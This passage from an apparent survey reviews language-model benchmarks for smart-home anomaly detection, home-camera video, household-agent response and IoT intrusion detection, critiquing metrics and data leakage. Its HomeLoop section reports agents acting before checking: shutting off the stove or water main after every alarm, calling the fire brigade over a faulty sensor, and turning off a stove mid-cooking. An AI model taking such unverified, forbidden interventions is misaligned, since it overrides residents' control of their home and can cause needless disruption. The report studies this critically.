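Consider a program that ignores its input and labels every sample "anomaly". On a test set that is half anomalies, it has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent, so:

```
F1 = 2 x 0.5 x 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667
```

Only two of the ten models had a higher F1 on sequences than a program that does not use the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.6 per cent, flagging 91 per cent of the anomalies but also 78 per cent of the normal sequences, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.8 per cent. The ten models averaged 60.5 per cent on sequences and 66.7 per cent on snapshots, where their average equalled the program's score.

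It would be wrong to conclude that the models learned nothing from the logs. F1 takes no account of normal samples that a model correctly leaves alone, so a cautious model gets little credit for its caution. Accuracy does count them. On a half-and-half test set, it is the mean of the recall and the share of normal samples that the model leaves unflagged:

```
accuracy = (recall + (1 - false positive rate)) / 2
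```

A classifier that flags everything or nothing scores 50 per cent on this measure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on snapshots, the formula gives 66.1 per cent, as in the paper's abstract. On sequences it gives 59.5 per cent, but the abstract has 57.8, and the paper contains no explanation for this small discrepancy.

The ranking on sequences changes a good deal:

| Model | F1 (%) | Rank by F1 | Accuracy (%) | Rank by accuracy |
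|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.1 | 8 | 63.3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.6 | 3 | 62.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.6 | 9 | 61.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.8 | 2 | 60.3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.3 | 6 | 59.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 1 | 56.4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 7 | 53.9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.6 | 10 | 53.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.3 | 4 | 53.6 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.3 | 5 | 51.5 | 10 |
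| Flagging everything | 66.7 | | 50.0 | |

GPT-5 moves from eighth place to first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to sixth. With 2,400 sequences, chance could shift each accuracy by about a point, so GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are effectively tied. The seven-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to be due to chance. Even the best model is only 13 points more accurate than a coin toss. Accuracy is higher on snapshots, where GPT-5 scores 81.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scores four points lower.

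Like F1, accuracy gives missed anomalies and false alarms equal weight. On sequences, Gemini 3 Pro had a recall of 79.8 per cent. Changing about 60 per cent of GPT-5's "normal" labels to alerts at random would match that recall, but it would raise GPT-5's false positive rate to 69 per cent, ten percentage points above Gemini's. A household that cares most about missed anomalies would therefore be right to prefer Gemini 3 Pro, despite its lower accuracy.

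In *HomeLoop*, a later benchmark of home robots, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged so many normal logs because the log alone was not enough for a diagnosis. That can only be part of the reason, because GPT-5 flagged 22 per cent of the same normal logs. Much of the difference between the two models must come from how readily each one flags a log. But no model did well enough to show that the logs were sufficient for a diagnosis.

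### Model size, shorter logs and solved examples

Zou and colleagues also tried three ways in which the results might improve, all on much smaller samples.

The paper also compares models of different sizes from the same family. With Meta's Llama 3.1, F1 on snapshots rose from 12.7 per cent for the version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to 25.4 for 70 billion and 41.0 for 405 billion. On sequences, the scores were 25, 0 and 50 per cent. The middle model scored 0 because it labelled every sequence normal. The paper does not give the sample size, but the percentages fit about 50 anomalous snapshots and 24 anomalous sequences. If so, the largest Llama found nine of the 24 anomalous sequences and the smallest found four, which is weak evidence of a trend.

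Larger models also seem better partly because they flag more often. In the main results, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-8B on snapshots by nearly 19 points of F1 but only three points of accuracy. On sequences, it had a higher F1 than Qwen3-8B but lower accuracy.

Before the main test, software had shortened the sequences by merging repeated readings and dropping minor changes, such as a television switching channels. To find out whether this affected the results, the researchers took 50 long sequences, put an anomaly into 25 of them and ran eight models on the full and shortened versions. Shortening cut the amount of text to be processed by more than half. Accuracy rose by 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and changed by four points or less for the other seven models, a net difference of at most two sequences. (The text names DeepSeek-R1 as the only model that got worse, but according to the figures it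 was DeepSeek-V3.) On the full versions, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 62 per cent but an accuracy of 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Models did worse on sequences than on snapshots. Zou and colleagues think the cause may be length, since language models tend to miss details in the middle of long inputs. If so, cutting the logs by half should have helped more than it did, although the shortened logs were still very long. The kind of anomaly may matter as much. Several types of sequence anomaly, such as a departure from the usual baseline or an ageing device, depend on what is normal for that home, and the model gets only one stretch of log and a one-line profile.

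Adding solved examples to the prompt helped more. Average F1 rose by 9.8 points on snapshots, to 80.8 per cent, and by 7.5 points on sequences, to 71.2 per cent. GPT-5 gained 21.4 points on sequences, while Qwen3-8B got worse. These averages come from 50 snapshots and 50 sequences, and the paper reports only F1 for them, so the gain could come from more accurate classification or from flagging more cases as anomalous. If half of the sequences were anomalous, flagging every sequence would give an F1 of 66.7 per cent, only 4.5 points below the reported average.

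The examples may also have taught the models what counts as an anomaly in SmartBench. A resident could supply past alerts for the same purpose, but most homes would have many false alarms and very few real anomalies.

### How far edited logs resemble homes

Editing gives researchers a known right answer for every sample, which recordings from homes rarely provide. The twin design also prevents a model from scoring well by learning, for example, that long logs or homes with many devices tend to be anomalous.

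However, the correct answer is the one the researchers had in mind, and the log may not contain it. SmartBench's list of anomaly types includes "unauthorized_entry", "progressive_device_compromise" and "power_theft_upstream", which are all conclusions about security. The back door that opened at 02:47 could have been labelled an unauthorised entry, a timing anomaly or a stuck motion sensor, depending on which anomaly the researcher intended, and the model would have received the same two events each time. This does not affect the detection scores, since all three count as anomalies, but it does affect the explanation scores, which compare the model's reason with the researchers' own. Another type, "apparent_anomaly_mostly_seasonal", sounds as if it should count as normal.

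If SmartBench labeled a sample as normal when it contained a sensor fault from the recordings of real homes, a model that flagged the fault would have been scored as wrong.

GPT-5 wrote part of the normal data and was also one of the models tested. It had the lowest false positive rate on snapshots, as one would expect if a model is less likely to flag normal data it wrote itself. The evidence for such an advantage is mixed, though. DeepSeek-V3 wrote none of the data and came close, at 7.4 per cent, but it also flagged far fewer anomalies. On normal sequences, GPT-5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 mini, which had checked the sequences, flagged 44 per cent of them. Separate false positive rates for the recorded and the GPT-written samples would settle the question, but the paper does not report them.

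Some anomalies may also have been too easy to detect. The only state listed for the front camera is "FAILURE_START:OFFLINE", which looks more like a note from the person staging the fault than a message a camera would send. A failed camera would stop sending messages, so in a real home the classifier would have to notice their absence. Anomalies would also be far rarer than one in two. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the most reliable test would use a physical home with volunteers, but say they could not afford one.

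Another way to handle poor detection is to give that job to a conventional program. *An Agentic AI Pipeline for Appliance-Level Energy Anomaly Detection and LLM-Driven Recommendations* (2026) describes a system in which a small neural network for each appliance flags unusual power use and a language model then diagnoses it. On 16 test scenarios, the commercially hosted models scored between 88.5 and 90.4 out of 100, so the choice among them made little difference. But 60 of the 100 points were for matching the expected urgency and mentioning the expected cause, and the scores don't show whether the alerts were right. The microwave detector raised alerts so often that the system treats them as needing corroboration.

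### Models that watch video

A camera at the back door could settle some of what two door messages leave open, such as whether anybody went through it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartHome-Bench*, tested this kind of evidence with 1,203 clips from home cameras, which they chose from more than 8,600 YouTube videos. The clips cover security, babies, children, older people, pets and wildlife, and human annotators labelled each as normal, abnormal or "vague abnormal". The models are from 2024, two generations or more behind current ones. These are their zero-shot results, in per cent, next to those of a program that flags every clip:

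| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.9 | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 55.2 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.4 | 31.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.4 | 25.7 | 39.4 |
| Flagging everything | 54.0 | 100 | 70.1 |

The last row follows from the result for VILA-13b, a small open model that labelled every clip normal and was right 46.05 per cent of the time. All five models in the table were more accurate than the program that flags every clip, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher F1 score. Claude's figures imply that it flagged about 42 per cent of the normal clips.

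The instructions affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, last in the table, reached 74.1 per cent accuracy when the prompt defined an anomaly and asked for a description and reasoning before the label. With three solved examples it reached 76.4 per cent, the best result of any model with either prompt, with an implied false positive rate of about 12 per cent. The same examples slightly lowered the accuracy of four other models.

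Zhao and colleagues then tried a chain of three requests, in which the model condenses the annotators' guidelines into rules, makes a first judgement, and reviews that judgement against the rules. This improved accuracy by 11.62 per cent over the zero-shot prompt. In their example, the model first labels a clip of a cat alone outdoors as normal, then changes the label because one of the rules lists unattended outdoor pets as an anomaly. The new label matches the annotators' label, but many cat owners would consider the first one correct. Some of the gain in accuracy must come from changes like this, where the model applies the annotators' rule without detecting anything more in the video.

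The "vague abnormal" label was used for clips that annotators could not agree on because they had too little context. The researchers scored these clips as abnormal, so a model that replied "cannot tell from this clip" could not have been marked correct, even though its answer would have been the closest to the annotators' own. *ALARM* (2025), which covers monitoring with similar models, notes that most existing systems do not report their confidence and cannot abstain when it is low.

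Newer models are better at understanding such footage. *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 home-camera clips. The questions range from the colour of a cat to what a visitor intends and what, if anything, the homeowner should do. Gemini 4 Argon, a current Google model, did best, answering 81.2 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Even this model had difficulty with counting and with the order of events. The researchers ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

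OpenHome's clips came from a user forum run by Wyze, the camera maker that employs the researchers, and owners had described what they thought each clip showed. Wang and colleagues did not accept descriptions such as "a thief on my porch" as true, since a clip may show somebody on a porch without showing that they are a thief. Every question therefore has an answer visible in the frames. This is sensible for a test of video understanding, but OpenHome does not measure whether a model recognises when a clip shows too little to answer a question. It also shares a weakness with SmartBench, because GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were tested on questions they had helped to draft, and both finished among the top four.

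*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to live monitoring. It showed thirteen models 481 videos that led up to an accident and 259 in which nothing went wrong, giving them only past and current frames. The strictest measure required a model's first warning to come after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident, and to name the right danger. No model met this standard in more than 20 per cent of cases. Models that caught more dangers also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation 0.64).

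Results were better on home and daily-life scenes than on driving scenes, with moderate recall and few false alarms. The researchers say this is because dangers at home, such as a baby climbing the rail of a crib, look unusual in themselves, while the seconds before a car crash look like ordinary traffic. This is encouraging for home cameras, but the team had removed any safe clip with even a marginal sign of danger, and ordinary family life has many such signs.

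### Agents that can check before they act

In all of these tests, the model has to judge whatever it receives, whereas an agent can ask for more.

Language models can mostly find the information they need about a smart home. *SMH-Bench* (2026) sets 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The tasks are residents' requests and contain no anomalies to detect, but they require skills that an investigating agent would need. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 85.2 per cent of tasks when it had to query the home for information as it went. Several models scored above 90 per cent on questions about the home's current state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 properly handled 61.3 per cent of vague requests when given a written summary of the home, and 91.3 per cent when it could query devices itself.

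Automations, which run in the background, were harder. As an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 64 per cent of the time when asked to set up rules such as turning on certain lights when a sensor detects motion. Working from a summary, the same model also did worse in larger homes, scoring 95.3 per cent in the simplest and 83.8 per cent in the most complex. According to the paper, tools help a model retrieve a device's state but don't help it decide what to query, what to ignore and when to stop.

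HomeLoop, from November 2026, tests what a model decides to do after an alert. ElMallah and colleagues simulate a house with sensors, cameras, residents and a wheeled robot. Four of the tasks begin with a smoke alarm, and the cause may be a pan about to ignite, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. A leak alarm can mean a burst hose, a spilled watering can or a faulty sensor. The alert contains only its type, the time and the device. The model can read other devices, take pictures, send the robot to look, message a resident, call the emergency services, or shut off the stove or the water.

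The researchers ran six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, twice on each of 20 tasks. Astra did best, with an average of 61.9 per cent across the five groups of tasks. Forbidden interventions contributed to 42 of the 122 failures, and missed interventions contributed to 16. The table shows how often each model shut off the stove or the water main after a smoke or leak alarm, and how long it took in simulated time.

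| Model | Real hazards (of 6) | Harmless or faulty alarms (of 8) | Median time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 8 | 0.5 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 8 | 0.6 s |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 | 24.8 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 | 22.7 s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 | 16.9 s |

Astra and Luna behaved like the program that flags everything. They shut something off after every alarm, so the shut-off did not indicate whether there was a hazard. They could have checked first but did not. Of the 40 shut-off commands from Astra, Luna and Gemini Robotics-ER 2, 39 came before the model had looked at any image. In the cooking task, Astra turned off the stove within 0.6 seconds and identified the cook about 15 seconds later.

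Acting before checking can be reasonable. Turning off a stove does little harm and is easy to undo, and many people would do it themselves on hearing a smoke alarm. ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that they count an unnecessary intervention as a failure, just like a missed emergency. But the models had time to check, since the overheating pan in the simulation takes 170 seconds to catch fire and the models that looked first typically acted within 25 seconds, although nobody had told the models how long they had. Astra called the fire brigade over a faulty smoke sensor, which is harder to excuse. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot unsafe actions by household robots on video, also reports many premature warnings from its top performers.

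Taking a picture first did not always prevent a wrong decision. Claude Sonnet 5 took one before every shut-off and still intervened in five of the eight harmless or faulty cases. Astra once photographed a tipped watering can and then turned off the water main. When the researchers removed Astra's access to the home's devices, it passed the spill task because it could no longer operate the valve.

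Images helped overall. With only text labels for the objects and people in view, Astra passed 9 tasks, down from 12 with images, and Gemma passed 8, down from 11. The labels gave a person's posture but not what they were lying on, and Astra called the emergency services for a resident asleep in bed. A text log gives even less detail, so missing context may also explain some of the false alarms on SmartBench.

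One task involved a real break-in and required the agent to call the emergency services and tell the resident. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna passed in both runs and Qwen3.5-9B in one, while Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Gemma failed both. Five of the six models correctly handled a false doorbell alert in both runs. Two runs per task in one simulated house are weak evidence of which model is best at spotting intruders, but the model with the highest overall score did not succeed at the break-in task.

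As the table shows, Gemma made no forbidden interventions in the main test, but it also made only one of the 20 emergency calls that its tasks in that house required. When ElMallah and colleagues ran it in ten more simulated homes, it made forbidden interventions in 15 episodes. It passed 42 per cent of the 174 combinations of home and task, compared with the 60 per cent expected from its results in the original house. In seven of the eight new homes that included the cooking task, it turned off the stove while the resident was using it.

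## Experiments on IoT network traffic and security logs

The smart-home benchmarks mostly compare language models with one another. Network security studies also compare them with conventional classifiers on the same records, which shows whether a language model improves on those classifiers. In the studies below, fine-tuned language models beat conventional classifiers that had little information to work with and tied with a better one, but they took much more computing power to run. Many of the scores near 100 per cent, for both kinds of classifier, reflect easy or flawed test data.

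### Packets, flows and staged attacks

This research covers the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning networked devices such as cameras, thermostats and industrial sensors. The devices exchange packets, small blocks of data with a header that gives the sender, the recipient and the protocol. A flow summarizes the packets in one exchange, including their number, size, rate and ports (numbered channels). When the door sensor reports "back door, open" at 02:47, a network monitor would record only a few small packets, usually encrypted, going from the hub to a company's server.

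The labels are also different, because researchers build a laboratory network, run known attack tools against it and label the traffic by attack. In a flood, or denial-of-service (DoS) attack, the attacker sends a device so much traffic that it stops responding. A distributed attack (DDoS) does this from many machines. A scan probes devices for weaknesses. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker secretly relays traffic between two devices and can read or change it. A classifier may have to separate attacks from normal traffic (a two-class task) or name the attack.

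### Three small models against four conventional classifiers

*Evaluating Language Models for Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs* (Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián, 2025) tested three open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on records from Edge-IIoTset, a laboratory dataset of about 21 million records with 14 kinds of attack. The study used a random forest, a conventional classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to select the seven most useful of the dataset's roughly 60 features. Every classifier was given only those seven features, in text form for the language models.

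The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Trained" means fine-tuned for the language models and trained in the ordinary way for the others. In the fifteen-class task, the classifier had to name the attack or answer "normal".

| Model | Two classes: zero-shot | Few-shot | Trained | Fifteen classes: zero-shot | Few-shot | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 51.0 | 65.7 | 100 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 73.2 |
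| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.4 | 45.7 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.8 | 90.8 | 100 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 58.7 |
| XGBoost | | | 100 | | | 51.9 |
| LightGBM | | | 100 | | | 51.6 |
| Random forest | | | 100 | | | 47.9 |
| Small neural network | | | 100 | | | 25.7 |

Without training, the language models were close to useless. In the fifteen-class task, Llama scored 0.7 per cent when given solved examples. Random guessing would score about 6.7 per cent if the classes were equally common, so most of Llama's answers probably matched none of the permitted labels.

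Fine-tuning changed the result. DeepSeek reached an F1 score of 0.72, averaged over the classes, against 0.49 for XGBoost, the best conventional classifier. With half as much training data, the scores were 0.75 and 0.50. The paper credits DeepSeek with generalising well from little data, but a simpler explanation is that each run stopped after at most 1,000 steps of eight records, so DeepSeek could not have seen all 10,500 records in the larger training set.

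A further test on 21,000 records in roughly their original proportions shows the effect of base rates. Fingerprinting attacks, which probe a device to find out what software it runs, are very rare in these records. Only about 1 per cent of DeepSeek's "fingerprinting" labels were correct, compared with 26 per cent on a balanced sample, although recall was slightly higher. DeepSeek found none of the man-in-the-middle attacks in the 21,000 records.

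### A spelling difference that reveals the label

Seven classifiers all scored exactly 100 per cent on the two-class task, which is suspicious. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, found a fault in Edge-IIoTset that could explain these scores. When a packet does not use a certain protocol, the dataset puts a zero in that protocol's columns. The dataset's creators processed the normal and attack recordings separately, and in four columns the zero was written as "0" for normal traffic and "0.0" for attacks. Any one of these columns alone separates every attack record from every normal one.

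Galal prepared the data according to the instructions that come with it, then ran six standard classifiers on it. Five scored exactly 100 per cent in all 15 test runs, including naive Bayes, a method too simple to learn most real attack patterns. After Galal corrected the main fault and some smaller problems, the average F1 fell to 0.95 for the best classifier and 0.70 for naive Bayes.

All four columns are among the seven features that Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián used, and they account for 54 per cent of the random forest's total feature importance. Galal tested no language models, so the connection is an inference, but it fits the other results. A zero-shot model is given no examples that link "0.0" to "attack". A few solved examples could reveal the pattern, which may be why Qwen rose from 39 to 91 per cent, and fine-tuning would make it obvious.

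### How strong was the competition?

The fault mainly separates attacks from normal traffic, so it cannot explain DeepSeek's lead in naming attacks. Part of the lead comes from comparing DeepSeek with a weak random forest, which was limited to seven features and reached an average F1 of 0.44. Ikbarieh, Gupta and Mahalal (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks*, gave a random forest a much fuller set of features from the same dataset, and it reached 0.93. Their forest also had about 1.5 million training records instead of 10,500, and one fewer attack to recognise.

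The choice of features affected how well floods were identified. The seven features describe DNS, MQTT and TCP, but not UDP or ICMP, which attackers also use for floods. On the balanced sample, DeepSeek often failed to identify UDP floods (F1 score 0.42) and ICMP floods (0.24). With the fuller features, the forest identified both almost perfectly.

For attacks on web servers, the order is reversed. DeepSeek scored 0.98 on SQL injection, in which the attacker inserts database commands into a web form, and 0.99 on password guessing. The forest with fuller features scored 0.83 on both. DeepSeek's better performance with less information is odd, and one of the seven features may be responsible. TCP options often include a timestamp, a counter that rises steadily while a machine runs. If the researchers staged each attack in a separate session, the counter's first digits would show which session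 a packet came from. A language model that reads the options as text could learn those digits, whereas the usual encoding for conventional classifiers treats each complete string as a separate category.

*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) lists TCP timestamp options among the fields that give traffic classifiers this kind of shortcut. This does not prove that DeepSeek used one, but repeating the test without the TCP options would show whether it did.

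### From an attack label to advice

Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián also fine-tuned all three models to recommend countermeasures along with the label. To create the training examples, they matched each of the 14 attacks by hand to an entry in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns with general countermeasures, and had DeepSeek rewrite the countermeasures for IoT devices.

The paper scored the advice by how closely it matched the expected text. DeepSeek and Llama matched it perfectly for several attacks, and Qwen's word-overlap score was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every attack. However, DeepSeek had written the expected text, so a high score shows that a model had learned to repeat the advice. Nobody tested whether the advice would stop an attack. The models also often gave the expected advice after naming the wrong attack. The paper counts this as a strength, but this pattern suggests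 that the advice did not depend on which attack the model named.

### One billion parameters and a random forest

*Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, using the CICIoT2023 dataset of traffic from 105 devices in a smart-home laboratory, including speakers, cameras and lights. The classifiers assigned each flow to one of 23 attacks or to normal traffic. The study used 500 flows per class for training and tuning, and 100 per class for the test.

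To turn a flow into text, the researchers kept 23 of its numerical features and gave them plainer names, such as "Time Between Packets" for "IAT". The prompt lists the features with their values, such as header length 20 and protocol type 6, then the possible classes, and ends with "Answer:". During fine-tuning, the model learned to write the correct class after that word.

| Model | F1 | Time for the whole test |
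|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.716 | 0.02 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.712 | 235 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0.699 | 1,051 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.679 | 680 s |
| Logistic regression | 0.678 | under 0.001 s |
| GPT-2 | 0.627 | 191 s |

The smallest Llama and the random forest are effectively tied, since chance could shift either score by about a point on 2,400 flows. The larger language models did slightly worse. Llama took about a tenth of a second per flow, nearly 10,000 times as long as the forest. That delay would matter on a busy network, but a home's door and motion sensors send too few events for it to be a problem.

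Llama's scores varied widely by kind of attack. It scored 0.97 or higher on ten kinds, mostly floods with unusual packets. It scored about 0.2 on scans for open ports or for the type of operating system, and about 0.4 on floods of connection requests. The dataset labels connection-request floods from one machine separately from those from many, and a single flow may not show how many machines took part. Ikbarieh and colleagues used only one label for these floods, and their random forest got a near-perfect score on them.

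Normal traffic was among the classes that Llama handled worst. It labelled 52 of the 100 normal flows as attacks, which is a false positive rate of 52 per cent if any attack label counts as an alert. On the same basis, recall calculated from the published figures is about 97 per cent. A home network carries mostly normal traffic, so nearly all the alerts on one would be false.

One reason may be that normal traffic made up only one twenty-fourth of the training data. The random forest from Ikbarieh and colleagues, trained on far more normal traffic from the same dataset, mislabelled about 1 per cent of normal traffic. But that was a different test, with fewer attacks and millions of training records, so it does not show that forests are inherently better at recognising normal traffic.

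### "Unseen" attacks with labelled examples

A language model might still be worth using if it could recognise attacks that were not in a conventional classifier's training data. Sudasinghe and colleagues tested this with ten attacks left out of the fine-tuning. They put 700 labelled flows of each attack in a searchable collection and kept 300 for testing. For each test flow, a program added the three most similar flows in the collection, with their labels, to the prompt. The model named the right attack 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

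The model had labelled examples of every attack it was supposed to discover, so the test was few-shot, although the paper calls it "zero-shot". The method would not help with an attack that nobody had recorded and labelled. The test also included no normal traffic, so the model never had to decide whether there was an attack.

Two attacks that overload web servers account for much of the accuracy, with F1 scores of 0.95 each. The other eight scored between 0.18 and 0.37. The search found at least one correctly labelled example for 63 per cent of the test flows, but the paper doesn't report how often the most similar flow had the right label. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the language model did better than the search alone. A comparison with a random forest trained on the same 7,000 examples would also have been useful.

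### Where scores above 99 per cent come from

In *LLM-Based Threat Detection and Prevention Framework for IoT Ecosystems*, Otoum, Asad and Nayak (2025) report 99.75 per cent accuracy for BERT Small, a compact language model that labels text but does not follow instructions or hold conversations. They fine-tuned it on two public datasets, IoT-23 and TON_IoT, writing out each connection as a short description of its ports, duration and volume. They claim large improvements over traditional methods, but their results table compares only three versions of BERT.

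Port scans make up 56 per cent of IoT-23, and man-in-the-middle attacks only 0.005 per cent of TON_IoT. The paper's F1 formula pools all classes, so F1 equals accuracy when every record has one label. A model could miss every man-in-the-middle attack with almost no effect on either score. According to the paper, the models had more trouble with rare classes.

Some attacks are also very easy to detect. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) compares Kitsune, a neural network detector that uses 115 features per packet, with a rule that raises an alert when the number of packets in a ten-second window is outside the usual range. The test data was a two-hour recording in which Mirai, a program that takes over IoT devices, spreads through a small laboratory network. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the rule caught 99.6 per cent of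 the attack packets and Kitsune caught 88.2 per cent. All normal activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins, which would be unlikely with real devices.

Researchers often split their flows at random into training and test sets, which can make the test easier still. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), neighbouring flows from the same recording are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test flows in the training data. The classifier can then score well by memorising the training flows. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the classifier during training. CICIoT2023 is especially prone to it. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that 54.8 per cent of the valid rows in a 39-feature version of the dataset were exact duplicates.

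Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, used 3.6 million flows from another laboratory to compare two ways of testing LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. They tested it either on recordings it had never seen or on a random split. With addresses removed, it caught 79.7 per cent of attack flows from new recordings and 93.7 per cent with the random split. When the researchers also removed ports and protocol details, it still caught a larger share of attack flows with the random split, but its precision was 73.4 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent on new recordings. Results also varied widely with the choice of recordings.

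The same laboratory data contained other clues to the labels. One machine had sent 99.5 per cent of the flows in six of the seven attack categories, so its address was almost enough to identify them as attacks. The researchers had also recorded each category at a different time. LightGBM detected 35.7 per cent of man-in-the-middle flows without timestamps and 99.5 per cent with them, because it had learned when the attack took place.

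Leakage affects language models too. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up to "Dos and Don'ts" that covers language models and shares some of its researchers. In its experiments, adding a fifth of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data raised the model's F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. Public datasets may also be in a model's original training data, and few developers disclose enough to rule this out. Evertz and colleagues found at least one of nine problems, including leakage, in all 72 papers they reviewed. Arp and colleagues had earlier found at least three of ten such problems in each of 30 papers on conventional machine learning.

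### What carries over to doors and motion sensors

Poor zero-shot results on network traffic may not carry over to smart-home sensor events, because a language model's training text contains much less about reset packets than about kitchens and bedtimes. ADL-LLM classified household activities well without being given examples. The models tested on network traffic were also small and are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what the largest current models could do.

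The gains from fine-tuning are harder to reproduce with household sensor data. A laboratory can generate 500 labelled examples of a flood attack in minutes, but no household has 500 recorded break-ins to train on. Researchers could stage break-ins or pool logs from many homes, but normal behaviour differs from home to home.

A high score for labelling packet floods is also weak evidence that a model can identify burglaries from sensor events, because a flood is itself the attack, whereas a door opening at 02:47 is only a possible sign of a burglary.

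Data leakage could easily affect tests on sensor events. Overlapping windows, like those in ADL-LLM, share many events, so a random split would put some of the same events in both the training and test sets. Successive snapshots of a quiet house may also be identical. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on part of SmartBench should keep each anomalous sequence and its normal twin in the same set. The benchmark's camera state "FAILURE_START:OFFLINE" may be the same kind of clue as Edge-IIoTset's "0.0".

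Classifiers can also fail on devices that were missing from their training data. Galal rebuilt Edge-IIoTset without the fault and trained classifiers with one device's normal traffic left out. Leaving out a soil-moisture, water-level or acidity sensor made almost no difference to most classifiers. Leaving out traffic in Modbus, a protocol used to control machinery, cut the random forest's accuracy, averaged over normal traffic and attacks, from 99.9 to 50.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. A home detector trained on thermometers and motion sensors might have similar trouble when a smart lock is added.

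Attacks that look like normal traffic are the most similar to the hard cases in a home, such as an intruder who has taken over a resident's phone app. In the data from Roy and Minu, an infected device sometimes contacted its controller through ordinary-looking lookups of internet addresses. All four kinds of classifier, which had only the size and timing of each flow, missed every one of these lookups. On the full set of attacks, the three more complex classifiers had almost identical average scores, which suggests that the features limited them more than the choice of model did. Roy and Minu propose examining many flows together over time, but they did not test this.

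## Tests of the explanations that models give

Most classifiers of network traffic return only a label. A language model also gives a reason, and a resident may rely on it to decide whether to call the police or change a battery. There is much less evidence about these reasons than about the labels. On SmartBench, the best model gave the expected cause for about three-quarters of the anomalous snapshots. Zou and colleagues did not test whether the data supported that cause or examine the reasons the models gave for their false alarms.

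### Five questions about one answer

Tests of an answer such as "anomaly, back door, someone may have tried to enter" can check whether the label is right, whether the answer names the right device, whether the stated cause is the true one, whether the log supports that cause, and whether the text reflects how the model reached its label. An explanation that passes the last check is called faithful.

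Suppose that a loose magnet on the door sensor produced the 02:47 log and the door never moved. Here is how some possible answers would do on the first four checks:

| Answer | Right label | Right device | Right cause | Log supports the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | No | | | |
| "Anomaly: the kitchen motion sensor has failed" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Anomaly: someone tried the back door" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
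| "Anomaly: the magnet on the back door sensor is loose" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Anomaly: the back door sensor reported an opening while the household is normally asleep. The log does not show why" | Yes | Yes | None given | No cause to support |

The loose-magnet explanation is a lucky guess, because the model would have written the same sentence if an intruder had opened the door. A test that checks only the cause would still give it full marks. The last answer says as much as the log can support, but it would lose marks on a test that requires a cause.

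Nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness from its text alone. A model might flag the log because of the hour and then cite the missing kitchen motion as its reason. A tester could check this by changing one detail at a time and running the model again. If the label stays "anomaly" after the tester adds motion in the kitchen, but becomes "normal" after the events are moved to 14:47, the hour mattered more than the motion. The tester would need to repeat each run, since the output can vary by chance.

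An explanation can be faithful or supported without being both. If a model labels every night-time opening a burglary and gives that rule as its reason, the explanation is faithful but unsupported, because the rule is bad. A model might also flag a log only because it contains the word "FAILURE" and then correctly point out that a camera is offline, which is a supported explanation but not the model's actual reason.

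### Naming the right device

SmartBench scores the choice of device by comparing the model's list with the researchers' list:

```
location score = devices on both lists / devices on either list
```

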